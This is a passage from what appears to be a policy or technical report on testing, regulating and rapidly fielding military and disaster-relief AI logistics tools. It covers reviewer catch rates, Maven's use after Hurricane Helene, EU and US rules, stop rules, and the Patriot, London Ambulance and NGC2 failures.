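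The total can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 40 errors included ten of each kind, and reviewers caught all ten overloaded trucks, nine deliveries to the wrong unit, six closed roads and three stale stock counts. They would score 70 percent despite missing most of the stale counts, which are the errors that leave batteries without ammunition. Ten is a small sample, so the true catch rate for stale counts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to 60 percent, but the result is enough reason to show the age of each count on the screen and test again.

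Testers can use the same method to choose a checking speed, by seeding errors and measuring the catch rates of full checks and rushed 90-second checks. If all changes are equally risky, full checks on 37.5 percent of them at a 70 percent catch rate find about 26 percent of all errors. Rushed checks on every change would find more if their catch rate were higher than 26 percent. With the ranked changes in the table, full checks prevent about 68 percent of the harm, so rushed checks would have to catch at least 68 percent of errors to prevent as much.

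Reviewers may be more alert during a test than on an ordinary night. If one test item in ten is wrong, they learn to expect errors, while the real rate may be one in 200. Planting errors in only 1 percent of the queue is more realistic, but the test takes longer. A team that checks 45 items an hour would need about 89 hours to see 40 planted errors.

Seeded errors also cover only the mistakes that somebody thought of. To estimate how many real errors there are, two reviewers can check the same outputs separately and compare their lists. If one finds 30 errors, the other finds 24 and 18 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 18 = 40. Together they found 36, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to overlook the same difficult errors, which is likely if they trained together and use the same database.

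Neither method reveals a fault that never reached the reviewer, such as a cracked gear that triggered no warning. Testers therefore need to include readings from parts that later failed without a warning.

### Why approval rates mislead

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 plans, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 97 percent of the plans. One rejects 30 plans, all of them wrong, and so catches 60 percent of the errors. The other rejects 30 at random and will probably catch one or two errors.

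Changes in the approval rate are just as hard to interpret. The rate rises when the tool improves, but Richard and colleagues point out that it also rises when approval becomes routine, so they want operators' rejections and reasons recorded. A falling rate could mean that the tool has got worse, a new reviewer is more careful, or someone has lost confidence in it after one bad plan.

A target for approvals would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by refusing less. Commanders would learn more from the share of seeded errors that reviewers caught, the share of correct items they rejected, the time they spent on each check and the number of approved plans that later proved wrong. If reviewers catch few of the seeded errors, the first remedy should be to give each reviewer fewer items or better information. Reprimanding a reviewer who had 90 seconds for a 4-minute check would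 probably just lead them to refuse more plans, many of them sound.

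## Moving a tool between relief, supply and combat

A reviewer who catches 70 percent of seeded errors in flood relief may catch far fewer when the road is under fire, because the mistakes are different and there is less time to find them. The tool's error rate can also change. Armed forces still have good reasons to move tools between settings, because a second tool costs money, and staff work faster with software they already know.

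### Three forms of dual use

The same tool can be used in both disaster relief and war. After Hurricane Helene struck the southeastern United States in September 2024, the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to map road closures, phone outages and supply needs for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). According to C4ISRNET's *How the Army is using AI during Hurricane Helene relief* (2024), the Pentagon had never used Maven for a hurricane before. Maven is known for targeting, but DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* also lists contested logistics among the purposes it was designed for.

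A supply tool can also be used for attack. A programmer can take a program that assigns trucks to ammunition deliveries and have it assign aircraft to targets instead. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects armed forces to use AI agents for everything from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Palantir makes targeting software and, as Terrill reports, will also build the Army's ammunition tracker, but a shared supplier is weaker evidence of dual use because the two products could be entirely separate.

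Logistics data and models can also help an opponent who obtains them. If shells, fuel and blood supplies pile up at one depot, an attack is probably coming. During the Vietnam War, U.S. forces put sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to look for North Vietnamese supply traffic. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the project "at best, mildly successful" and easily spoofed. An opponent with a copy of the real stock database would have to guess much less. One who also stole the route planner could run it on the same road data to predict convoy routes.

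During the response to Hurricane Helene, Maven tracked the troops sent to the worst-hit areas. A podcast from War Room (2026), the U.S. Army War College's online journal, describes the mission as Maven's first use on an unclassified network. Using that network made sense in North Carolina because local officials and FEMA needed to see the same map. In a war, the same display on the same network could give away the position of every unit shown.

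### Why evidence from a flood doesn't carry over

| | Flood | Contested supply route |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Public road reports, aerial pictures, calls from residents who want help to arrive | Unit reports, intelligence, sensors, with gaps where units stay silent |
| Tempo | Water usually rises and falls over hours or days, and forecasters can often predict it | A strike can close a bridge in seconds, and the enemy chooses when |
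| Deception | Mostly mistakes and rumours | Decoys, false reports and roads left open as bait |
| Communications | Damaged masts and power lines, which crews repair | Jamming, and a radio signal may reveal the sender's position |
| Cost of an error | Late supplies, a stranded truck or a missed rescue | The same, plus an ambush or a unit without ammunition |

Disaster relief and combat share some problems. After Helene, false information about FEMA's work spread online, and the agency said the falsehoods threatened the response. Communications links also failed, and officials told reporters that Maven could get data out of places with almost no communications. But nobody was jamming those links, so Helene provides little evidence of how Maven would cope with an enemy who was.

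An opponent can even reverse the right answer. Suppose a convoy can take a 2-hour road or a 3-hour road. In a flood, if both are open, the tool should choose the 2-hour road every time. In a war, an enemy who has noticed the habit can wait there. If an ambush costs the equivalent of L hours, and the enemy can cover only one road, the average costs are:

- Always the short road, with the enemy waiting on it: 2 + L
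- A coin toss between the roads: 2.5 + L/2

The coin toss gives the same average travel time whichever road the enemy covers, provided the enemy can't see which one the convoy takes in time to move. If L, the delay from an ambush, is 20 hours, the coin toss takes 12.5 hours on average, compared with 22 for the short road when the enemy covers it. The coin toss is faster on average in that case whenever an ambush delays the convoy by more than one hour. In a test under flood conditions, the coin toss would have scored worse, because it adds half an hour to the average trip.

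Tools that move from combat to relief can fail too. A damage classifier trained on bombed buildings may rely on craters and broken roofs, which a flooded house doesn't have. A route planner set to avoid enemy fire might send drinking water on a needlessly long route. Software that hides unit locations by default may also hide the nearest water truck from the charity that needs it.

### What to retest

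Some evidence about a tool still applies when it moves between relief, supply and combat. A program that correctly adds up the weight on a truck will still do so in another country, as long as nobody has changed the software and the weights in the database are right. Evidence about forecasts, classifications, routes and people's reactions usually doesn't apply in the new setting. For example, a tool that passed its test on 299 flood deliveries has an unknown error rate on a contested route.

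| Item | What to retest in the new setting |
|---|---|
| Permitted error rate | Recalculate it from the harm of an error and of a delay there |
| Input data | Check sources, units of measure, image sharpness and the age of each figure |
| Model | Run new cases that the developers have never seen, and report each type separately |
| Goal and limits | Confirm what the tool tries to minimise, and which roads, loads and hours it may use |
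| Deception | Plant believable false reports and see whether the tool or its users notice |
| Communications | Cut the links for minutes, hours and days, then restore them with conflicting data |
| Tempo | Feed in changes at the expected peak rate and count how many reviewers can check |
| Reviewers | Seed errors typical of the new setting and measure the catch rate again |
| Fallback | Switch the tool off and have the new users do the job without it |
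| Access | Find out who can see the data, what they could infer from it and who will delete it |
| Law | Ask which rules apply to the new use, including use by partners |

A disaster agency that borrows an army tool tonight can't do all of this. It should first check the input data and the tool's goal, because running a few familiar cases for an hour can reveal a wrong unit of measure or a route setting left over from combat. Until someone has tested the rest, the agency can use the tool to display information and let people decide where to send crews. Users still have to check the displayed information, since an outdated road closure can mislead a driver even if the software recommends nothing.

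### Why resupply and air strikes share their mathematics

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare planning ammunition deliveries to artillery with planning weapon deliveries by aircraft, and write that mathematically "these are the same". Both send packages from storage sites to destinations with a limited fleet. In a simplified version, let x(i,j) equal 1 if vehicle i makes delivery j and 0 if it doesn't, and let c(i,j) be the cost of that trip. The software then looks for the plan that does the following:

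- Minimises the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j) over all vehicles and deliveries
- Gives each delivery j exactly one vehicle, so the x(i,j) for that delivery add up to 1
- Keeps the total weight of each vehicle's deliveries within its capacity, Q(i)

| Part of the problem | Ammunition resupply | Air strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Package | Pallet of shells | Bomb or missile |
| Starting point | Supply point | Air base |
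| Vehicle i | Truck and driver | Aircraft and crew |
| Destination j | Artillery battery | Target |
| Capacity Q(i) | Weight the truck can carry | Weapons the aircraft can carry |
| Deadline | Before the battery runs out | Planned time of the strike |

Suppose each of two vehicles can make one trip. Vehicle A needs 2 hours to reach destination X and 3 to reach Y, while vehicle B needs 3 hours to reach X and 7 to reach Y. Sending A to X and B to Y takes a total of 9 hours, even though A gets its shortest trip. Sending A to Y and B to X takes a total of 6. The second plan has the lower total whether X is an artillery battery waiting for shells or a bridge that a commander wants to destroy, because the calculation uses only the hours.

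The similarity is limited to scheduling. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that the two problems differ in cargo, vehicles, scale and complexity, and strike aircraft may also need tankers, escorts and electronic warfare support. For strikes, scheduling is one stage of a 72-hour process, and the study estimates that software could cut that stage from 12 to 18 hours to a few. In the earlier stages, people nominate targets and match each with a weapon, and according to the study, AI is unlikely to choose weapons reliably.

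Some of the worst errors also begin in the stages before scheduling. Staff keep target lists in spreadsheets and slides, and copies at different headquarters stop matching. If staff move a building to the no-strike list because of new information but one office still has the old copy, the building remains a target there, and a scheduler will plan a strike on it as it would on any other target. In resupply, an outdated list might send shells to a battery that has moved, but the driver could bring them back.

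### Whether a tool is "only logistics"

Using the same mathematics as a weapon is a poor reason to treat a supply tool like one. UPS solves the same kind of problem, and nobody regards its software as a weapon. Wood and colleagues also treat logistics separately from targeting and weapons. When a tool is labelled "logistics", testers know to look for empty fuel tanks and overloaded trucks, and legal reviewers have more time for software that helps to choose whom to attack. The label may also help allies work together. In *The Path of Least Resistance*, Konaev and Chahal (2021) present logistics as an area where countries can cooperate on military AI more easily than in most others.

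The argument against labelling such a tool "logistics" is that it may be connected to combat systems. The ammunition planner that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose would read Maven's target lists and help to set the pace of attack, and its choice of which battery to supply would affect which targets the army could hit. They also object to treating data on stocks, crews and truck availability as local administrative data, and call it "warfighting information". An office that approves such a tool under the lighter checks it uses for warehouse software may miss these links to combat.

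Both arguments are reasonable, and an approval can address them by describing what the software may do instead of naming a product category. For example, it could allow a planning tool to schedule trucks for one brigade and read the target list to forecast demand, but not to change the list or send an order to fire. The limit on fire orders matters in Maven, which can already pass them to artillery once a person approves them. If someone later removes a limit, the office has to review the tool again, whatever it is called.

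*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British think tank RUSI, argues that the focus on targeting has drawn attention away from logistics, and asks where safeguards should differ between uses. A gearbox forecasting tool and an ammunition planning tool may need quite different safeguards, even though both are used for logistics.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU AI Act exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* warns that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover. A supply planner that an army uses only for its own troops is outside the Act. If a civil agency borrows the planner for a week of flood relief, the Act applies to that use, because a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya extends it to temporary as well as permanent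 use for civilian or humanitarian purposes. The agency then has to make sure that the tool complies, while the army can keep using it under the exemption.

*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, published by Tech Policy Press, argues that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. The Act does specify when civil use brings a tool within its scope. It helps less with a practical problem the article raises. The tool may have been trained on classified data or on data people never agreed to share, and a civil agency may be unable to inspect those data.

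The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" uses, which include dispatching emergency services, setting their priorities and triaging patients. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples close to the tools in disaster response:

| Tool | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Predicts how a wildfire will spread and recommends where to send crews | High risk, although staff make the decision |
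| Interprets weather data before a likely emergency, to help people place crews in advance | A listed use, but exempt as preparatory work |
| Shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them | A listed use, but exempt for the same reason and as a narrow task |
| Forecasts floods or fires in general, with no link to dispatch | Not a listed use |

Calling software a decision aid therefore doesn't keep it out of the high-risk group. The wildfire and weather tools are hard to tell apart because both advise on where firefighters should be and leave the decision to people. They seem to differ in how specific the advice is and whether the emergency has begun. A damage map that ranks buildings for rescue crews looks closer to the wildfire tool. The same model would be exempt if an army used it only to judge the effect of its own bombing. Damage labels can also fall under another high-risk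 heading if a public authority uses them to decide who gets essential assistance.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a planning tool can count as high risk if its supplier advertises it for every kind of emergency, even if the terms of service exclude dispatch. An agency that adapts a lower-risk tool to dispatch crews can take on the legal duties of a provider, as if it had built the tool. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

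An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. They include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, and the people who oversee a tool must understand automation bias. According to the Commission's draft, providers and deployers of older systems for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

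### What the US rules cover

In civil agencies such as FEMA, the main rule is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep it under human oversight and give the people it affects a way to appeal. They had a year to meet these requirements. A tool that told FEMA which district to search first would probably count as high-impact.

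The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems. Under federal law, these include software for commanding military forces and systems critical to a military mission. Routine business applications don't count as mission-critical, and the law lists logistics as an example, alongside payroll. So whether a tool is "only logistics" can affect which rules apply to it. A program that orders tyres for a base in Texas may come under the civil rules, while an ammunition planner inside Maven would probably count as part of a command system.

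The Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems in October 2024, which lists prohibited and high-impact uses. Pentagon policy has since put more weight on speed. In January 2026, Secretary Hegseth ordered every part of the department to catalogue its data and expose its interfaces at all classification levels. Before fielding a tool, an office should ask its lawyers which parts of the 2024 framework still apply.

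The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, and excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapons.

| Tool and use | EU AI Act, if in the EU | OMB M-25-21, if in the US | Directive 3000.09, if in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
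| Civil tool that dispatches flood rescue crews | High risk from December 2027 | Probably high-impact | No |
| Army repair assistant for its own trucks | Exempt | Possibly covered | No |
| Ammunition planner inside a command system | Exempt | Probably not covered | No |
| Scheduler for strikes on targets that people chose | Exempt | Not covered | Not by itself |
| Armed drone that selects and attacks targets | Exempt | Not covered | Yes |

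Nearly the same rules apply to the ammunition planner and the strike scheduler. A separate scheduling program may fall outside the weapons directive whether or not it is labeled "logistics", so people who fear that the label lets attack software escape the directive are only partly right. The Pentagon's operational test rules can still apply to both programs.

### Legal reviews and export controls

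States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must review whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The United States hasn't joined, but its policy requires legal reviews of weapons. A truck scheduler wouldn't normally need a review because it isn't a weapon. Lawyers disagree about whether software that helps plan attacks needs one, so a cautious office would ask for a review before using a supply scheduler for strikes.

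Under the law of armed conflict, an ammunition truck is a lawful target, and a truck that carries only food for civilians generally isn't. Planning software that fills every truck to save fuel might put shells and relief supplies in the same load, which would expose the food and the driver to a lawful attack. If a force handles both kinds of cargo, the software needs a rule that keeps them apart.

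Export controls depend more on what a tool contains than on what its supplier calls it. US arms export rules cover technical data for operating, repairing or maintaining defence articles, so a repair assistant loaded with attack helicopter manuals may hold controlled data. Showing one of its answers to a foreign mechanic can count as an export, even in the United States. A flood map made from public images would rarely raise this problem.

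Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco suggest using AI to apply release rules automatically and prepare a separate version of each air plan for each partner country. That would save staff a tedious job, but an error could reveal secrets, and the disclosure couldn't be undone. Testers should put forbidden details in trial documents and count how many the AI fails to remove, and a person should approve each release until the results are good.

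### The dispute over shared tools

Supporters argue that disasters give staff practice they can't get from a slide presentation. A defence official told DefenseScoop that working outside the military's "comfort zone" would make his colleagues more effective anywhere. Col. Sean Shields, who commanded an engineer brigade in the relief effort, told War Room that fast information is critical in combat and when saving lives at home. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also want command centres to use new tools in real operations so users can report problems to the software engineers.

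The relief work probably gave people practice with Maven, and connecting military and FEMA data before the next storm is probably useful too. But the officials who briefed reporters declined to give measures of success or explain how the relief work might help tune Maven for the battlefield. The Helene response is evidence that people could set up and use the system, but it doesn't show that supplies arrived sooner because of Maven or that its answers would be reliable in combat.

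One objection is that a list of damaged homes, medical needs and missing relatives could be used for surveillance as well as rescue. C4ISRNET reports that the military had earlier used similar technology to monitor disease during the COVID-19 pandemic and to track individuals during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. During the Helene response, officials said they used public data as far as possible and avoided battlefield data. That protects military secrets more clearly than it protects residents, since Maven also drew on FEMA's survey data about needs. Before a disaster, the agencies could agree on what the military may keep, when it must delete the rest and whether anyone may use the data to train a targeting model.

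Another objection is that military software can make aid look partisan. In a war, relief workers often need every side to believe that they aren't helping the enemy. They could lose that trust if their delivery list were in a system known for targeting, even if nobody misused it. In 2019, privacy and human rights groups criticised the UN's World Food Programme for working with Palantir on its logistics. The agency replied that it would keep control of its data. The objection is much weaker for a hurricane in North Carolina, where the troops were helping their own country's civil authorities. It is strongest where the army that owns the tool is also fighting nearby. Aid agencies there have good reason to use a separate system and share only what is needed to keep their drivers safe.

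Critics also object to commercial AI models in defence work. Engineers who write safety-critical software usually have to identify each hazard and show how the design controls it. Developers of a general language model can't do that for every question a soldier might ask, and a later version may answer differently. Supporters can reply that a mechanic looking up a manual page doesn't need software built to the same standard as an aircraft's flight controls, and that a model an army built for itself could well be worse. This reply is convincing for low-risk questions that can be checked quickly against the manual, but much less so if the same model drafts orders for a convoy under fire, when the crew may have no time to check them and no manual that covers them.

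## Fielding in a hurry and handling failure

A force at war may have to use a tool before anyone has finished testing it. On 9 January 2026, U.S. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept more of the risk of doing so.

### The January 2026 memorandum

Hegseth's memorandum set out an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon is now called. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, so "speed wins", and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system pursues the goals people intended, and officials often use to mean agreement between offices. So he may have been accepting tools that sometimes do the wrong thing, or only tools that some offices haven't agreed to.

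Several of his instructions affect logistics tools:

- The department must be able to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive requirements that don't come from statute.
- Seven flagship projects have to report how fast they deploy software.
- Figures on usage and mission impact will be the main basis for deciding which AI tools keep their funding.

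Hegseth also ordered "blockers" removed, in a sentence that lists test and evaluation alongside contracting and hiring. This could mean removing whatever slows tests down, or removing tests that slow fielding. A test officer can follow the first reading without giving up any evidence. The 299 correct answers in the earlier test example would take one person about 45 weeks to produce, but 11 people could finish them in about a month. If they do that before the next model comes out, they can test that model in days and reuse the cases on later ones.

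### The argument over speed

In July 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called moving too slowly the biggest risk to national defence (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*, 2026). In logistics, the best argument for speed is that units already rely on poor information. A brigade that plans from unreliable stock reports and week-old spreadsheets makes mistakes too, and it keeps making them while testers work on the replacement. Fielding a system early also lets users find faults that no tester thought of.

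One reply is that no single rule about delay can suit every tool. By the earlier calculation of the harm errors could do, a ration planner may be worth using at an error rate that would be intolerable in a tool that gives torque values for a helicopter's rotor.

Hegseth wants the department to learn quickly from users, but it can do that only if somebody counts the errors. None of the metrics he named is explicitly an error rate. Usage is a poor substitute, because soldiers will use a bad tool if their commander orders them to.

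Fast adoption may also change who makes decisions. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, see the Pentagon's push as a shift in decision-making authority. In a supply office, that shift could happen without anyone ordering it, once planners get used to sending whatever the AI drafts.

Distinguishing between releasing a tool quickly and correcting it quickly makes much of the disagreement easier to settle. At Dhahran in 1991, soldiers died because a correction came too late, which supports Driscoll. In London in 1992, the harm came from launching an unfinished system across a whole city. An office can be cautious about the first release and still send out corrections within hours.

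### A limited release

A limited release lets a unit use a tool early while restricting the harm it can do. The order for an imaginary fuel planner might look like this:

| Part of the order | Example |
|---|---|
| Use | Drafts fuel deliveries for one brigade and can't send orders |
| Conditions | Roads in the rear area, stock counts less than 6 hours old |
| Risk owner | The brigade's executive officer, by name |
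| Expiry | Noon on day 30, when the software stops drafting |
| Parallel manual work | Staff plan one randomly chosen delivery a day by hand before they see the draft |
| Postponed test | A 72-hour continuous run, due by day 20. Until then, staff restart the software every 8 hours |

The risk owner, who accepts the possible harm on the force's behalf, should be someone whose own units will suffer from a bad plan. The supplier is therefore a poor choice, as is a program office that has promised a delivery date.

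The expiry date should switch the software off unless someone renews the approval. A review date is weaker because a busy staff can postpone it while the tool keeps running. At the expiry date, the risk owner can check the tool against the 30 plans that staff made by hand. Finding no errors in those 30 cases would rule out only error rates above about 9.5 percent. That result may justify another 30 days with the same brigade, but not extending the tool to a second brigade.

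Testers can postpone a test if a restriction takes its place. Restarting the software every 8 hours stands in for the 72-hour run, and limiting it to rear areas stands in for tests under fire. Each postponed test needs a date and a person responsible for it, or it will probably never happen. Before the first day of use, however, someone has to confirm that the off switch works, the software records its inputs, units of measure match, and staff can do the job without the software.

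### A daily stop rule

Suppose the risk owner has accepted an error rate of 2 percent. Reviewers check 100 randomly chosen outputs a day, and the unit stops using the tool if they find 6 or more errors. If the tool's true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding exactly k errors is:

C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k)

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from 100. The chance of a stop is the sum of the results for 6 or more errors.

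| Stop at | Chance of stopping a tool that errs 2% of the time | Chance of stopping a tool that errs 8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | 5.1% | 91% |
| 6 errors | 1.5% | 82% |
| 7 errors | 0.4% | 70% |

With a limit of 6, a sound tool stops needlessly about once every 65 days. A tool that errs 8 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of stopping by the end of the second day. If each false stop means a day of manual planning for the staff, that seems a fair tradeoff.

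The daily rule is much weaker against a small decline. On any one day, it has only a 21 percent chance of stopping a tool whose error rate has doubled from 2 to 4 percent. Adding a weekly rule that stops a tool at 23 errors in 700 checks would stop that tool in about 86 percent of weeks, and one still at 2 percent in about 1.6 percent of weeks. The daily rule is still needed because a sudden fault could do harm for days before the weekly count reached 23.

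Reviewers also miss some errors, and the rule counts only the ones they catch. If they catch 70 percent, a tool with an 8 percent error rate appears to have a 5.6 percent rate, and the chance of a stop falls from 82 to 49 percent. Lowering the limit to 5 errors raises that chance to about 66 percent, with false stops on about 1.4 percent of days. So the unit has to measure its reviewers' catch rate before it chooses a limit.

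One hundred checks at 4 minutes each take 6 hours 40 minutes, so a small staff may manage only 50 and need a different error limit. Whatever the limit, staff should stop using the AI after a single error that could kill someone, such as a wrong torque value for a rotor bolt.

### From the first warning to normal work

The table shows one workable way to divide authority when a tool fails. Far more people should be allowed to stop the tool than to restart it.

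| Step | What happens | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice | Someone reports a suspicious output with its time and a copy of the screen | Anyone, without permission |
| 2. Stop or restrict | The unit switches the tool off, or lets it display data but not recommend anything | Any operator or reviewer can stop it. Only the risk owner can choose the milder restriction |
| 3. Switch to the fallback | Staff start working by hand, with the most urgent requests first | The shift leader |
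| 4. Trace and correct | Staff find every decision since the tool last worked properly and correct those that are wrong | The risk owner, with the commanders of affected units |
| 5. Warn others | Every unit with the same version gets a message | The program office, or the risk owner if the office is slow |
| 6. Preserve logs | Someone copies the inputs, outputs, software version and user actions | The system administrator. Only the investigator may release them for deletion |
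| 7. Fix | Engineers correct the software or the data | The program office |
| 8. Retest | Testers run the case that failed and a set of older cases | A tester who doesn't work for the supplier |
| 9. Restore | The unit restarts the tool, at first for limited use | The risk owner, with the test result in writing |

Suppose an update at 6 am makes a division's fuel planner treat gallons as litres. At 2 pm, a battalion that asked for 5,000 gallons receives 5,000 litres, or about 1,320 gallons. The driver reports the shortfall, and the shift leader turns the planner off.

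Staff have turned off a faulty planner that had issued 24 delivery orders since 6 am. Nine trucks haven't left, so staff correct their loads. Eleven are on the road, so staff radio the units waiting for them to find out which will run out of supplies first. The last four have already delivered, and those units need a second truck. Turning off the planner didn't correct any of these orders, so staff have to trace them before engineers understand the fault.

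A useful warning to other divisions would give the version number, the symptom and an instruction. An example would be "Version 4.2 sends about a quarter of the fuel requested. Stop using it and check every order since 6 am."

Although preserving logs is the sixth step, the software should start copying them as soon as the planner stops, because restarting a computer can erase its memory. Before the last step, staff also have to enter every delivery they planned by hand while the planner was off. Otherwise the restored planner will start from that morning's stock figures and send fuel to units that already have it.

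### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery that protected the nearby air base never engaged the missile. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and its 1970s computer lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations.

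The Patriot's radar predicts where a missile will appear next and searches only that area, called the range gate. The clock error shifted the range gate by about 55 metres after 8 hours, 137 after 20 hours and 687 after 100. The Army had designed the system to operate for only a few hours in one place, but the battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours.

| Date in February 1991 | Event |
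|---|---|
| 11th | The Patriot office in Alabama receives Israeli data showing a 20 percent shift of the range gate after 8 hours |
| 16th | The office releases corrected software |
| 21st | It warns users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, without giving a number of hours |
| 25th | The Scud hits the barracks |
| 26th | The corrected software reaches Dhahran |

Army officials knew that the Patriot would lose track of a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The Israeli data showed a shift of 20 percent after 8 hours, or 2.5 percent an hour, so the limit was about 20 hours. According to GAO, the officials didn't do this calculation because they assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for that long.

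Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock to zero. If crews had been told to restart every 8 hours, each battery would have been down for at most four and a half minutes a day, and the six batteries at Dhahran could have taken turns. A restarted battery's radar would have searched the right place for this Scud, though nobody can know whether the battery would have destroyed it.

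The office corrected the software quickly, in five days, but lost time sending it to Saudi Arabia and writing a warning that crews couldn't act on. The first evidence of the fault came from Israel, where commanders had attached data recorders to their Patriots. American commanders had refused to do so because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

The same question applies to supply software that keeps running totals. If testers ran a stock forecast for 8 hours and a unit leaves it on for three weeks, the unit is using it for longer than it was tested, even if the screen looks normal.

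### London's ambulance dispatch system

At 7 am on 26 October 1992, London's ambulance service began using new software across the whole city to track ambulances and choose which one to send. Managers had decided to launch it all at once instead of gradually, removed the paper backup and told staff to send only the ambulances that the computer proposed. South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) lists 81 faults that were still open that morning, including two that the service's own classification said would make the system unworkable in operation until fixed.

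The software needed nearly perfect information about where each ambulance was. Radio blackspots, faulty equipment and crews who pressed the wrong button meant that it didn't get it. The inquiry team described how the trouble fed on itself:

1. With wrong locations, the software sent two ambulances to one patient or chose one that was too far away.
2. Each mismatch created a message for staff to deal with. The messages piled up and slowed the software.
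3. Patients waited longer, so callers rang again.
4. The extra calls delayed the answering of new ones. At the worst point, phones rang for about 10 minutes on average.

At one stage somebody cleared the queue of messages to speed up the computer. This probably increased the number of patients with no ambulance on the way, because the queue was also a record of unfinished work.

Two days after the launch, Health Secretary Virginia Bottomley blamed "exceptional circumstances" in Parliament (Hansard, 1992). The inquiry team later found that crews had carried fewer patients than on an average October day. Most of the extra calls were duplicates or came from people asking where their ambulance was. An investigator should be as careful as the inquiry team when a supplier blames heavy use for a failed supply plan.

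On the afternoon of 27 October, staff went back to a familiar method in which the computer took the calls and printed them, and people chose the ambulances. This worked reasonably well until shortly after 2 am on 4 November, when the system froze. Three weeks earlier, a programmer had accidentally left in code that used up a little memory each time an ambulance went out. A second server should have taken over, but nobody had tested it with the printers. Staff listened to recordings of the calls to make sure they had missed none, then switched to paper. Few people were calling at that hour, so the disruption was small.

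Newspapers reported deaths from the delays, but the inquiry team found that no coroner had attributed a death to a late ambulance. It is therefore unclear how much harm the delays did.

The service had been warned. In March 1992, its systems manager asked for a test of the communications network under full load, but the board never saw his review. A full check of the radio network was planned for after the launch. The chief executive wrote that there was no evidence the software would prove unreliable, and the inquiry team objected that a lack of bad news could not replace a test. The inquiry team recommended relaunching in stages, with people choosing the ambulances until the location data had proved reliable. They expected the first stage to take two to three months and the whole system up to four years.

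### The Army's prototype command system

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is meant to replace separate U.S. Army systems for artillery, airspace, logistics and other functions. The defence company Anduril, working with Palantir and Microsoft among others, was field-testing a prototype eight weeks after winning the contract.

On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official who authorises the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that it should count as "very high risk". Reuters saw the memo, and its report appears in BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). Any authorised user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army hadn't assessed. One had 25 serious weaknesses in its code, and three others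 each had over 200 weaknesses that still needed assessment. Chiulli also criticised an apparent rush to add capabilities without real oversight (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*).

The Army replied that its process had worked. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo had helped the program sort out and reduce the weaknesses. Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*, quotes him as saying he thought only one application still had weaknesses. He said many of the problems had taken days or weeks to fix. Anduril called the memo outdated. Palantir said nobody had found weaknesses in its platform, which doesn't answer the complaint about other companies' applications.

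Garciga's reply is reasonable, because a prototype is the right place to find such faults. But the only evidence for the fixes is his word and Anduril's. The missing log is especially serious for handling failures, because if an intruder had changed a stock figure, staff could not have found out who did it or which orders used the false number.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that in December, Congress was considering withholding half of the program's money until it had enough proof that the system worked.

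About 10,000 soldiers took part in a July 2026 test in the Mojave Desert. DefenseScoop's *Ready, but not done* (2026) reports that some equipment overheated, connections failed fairly often and some applications didn't show all the data soldiers needed. Soldiers cooled antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Security seems to have improved. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes how monitoring software detected one application behaving oddly and isolated it while staff investigated.

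On 29 July, the Army declared NGC2 ready for more units, starting with the headquarters of I Corps later in the year. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division tested it, called it "ready but not done". Gen. Christopher LaNeve, the acting Army chief of staff, said the Army would abandon parts that didn't perform as promised. This plan is close to a limited release, since the Army is extending the data software first and may drop some hardware. The officials didn't say what error or failure rate would make them withdraw a part that units already use.

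### Losing the supplier

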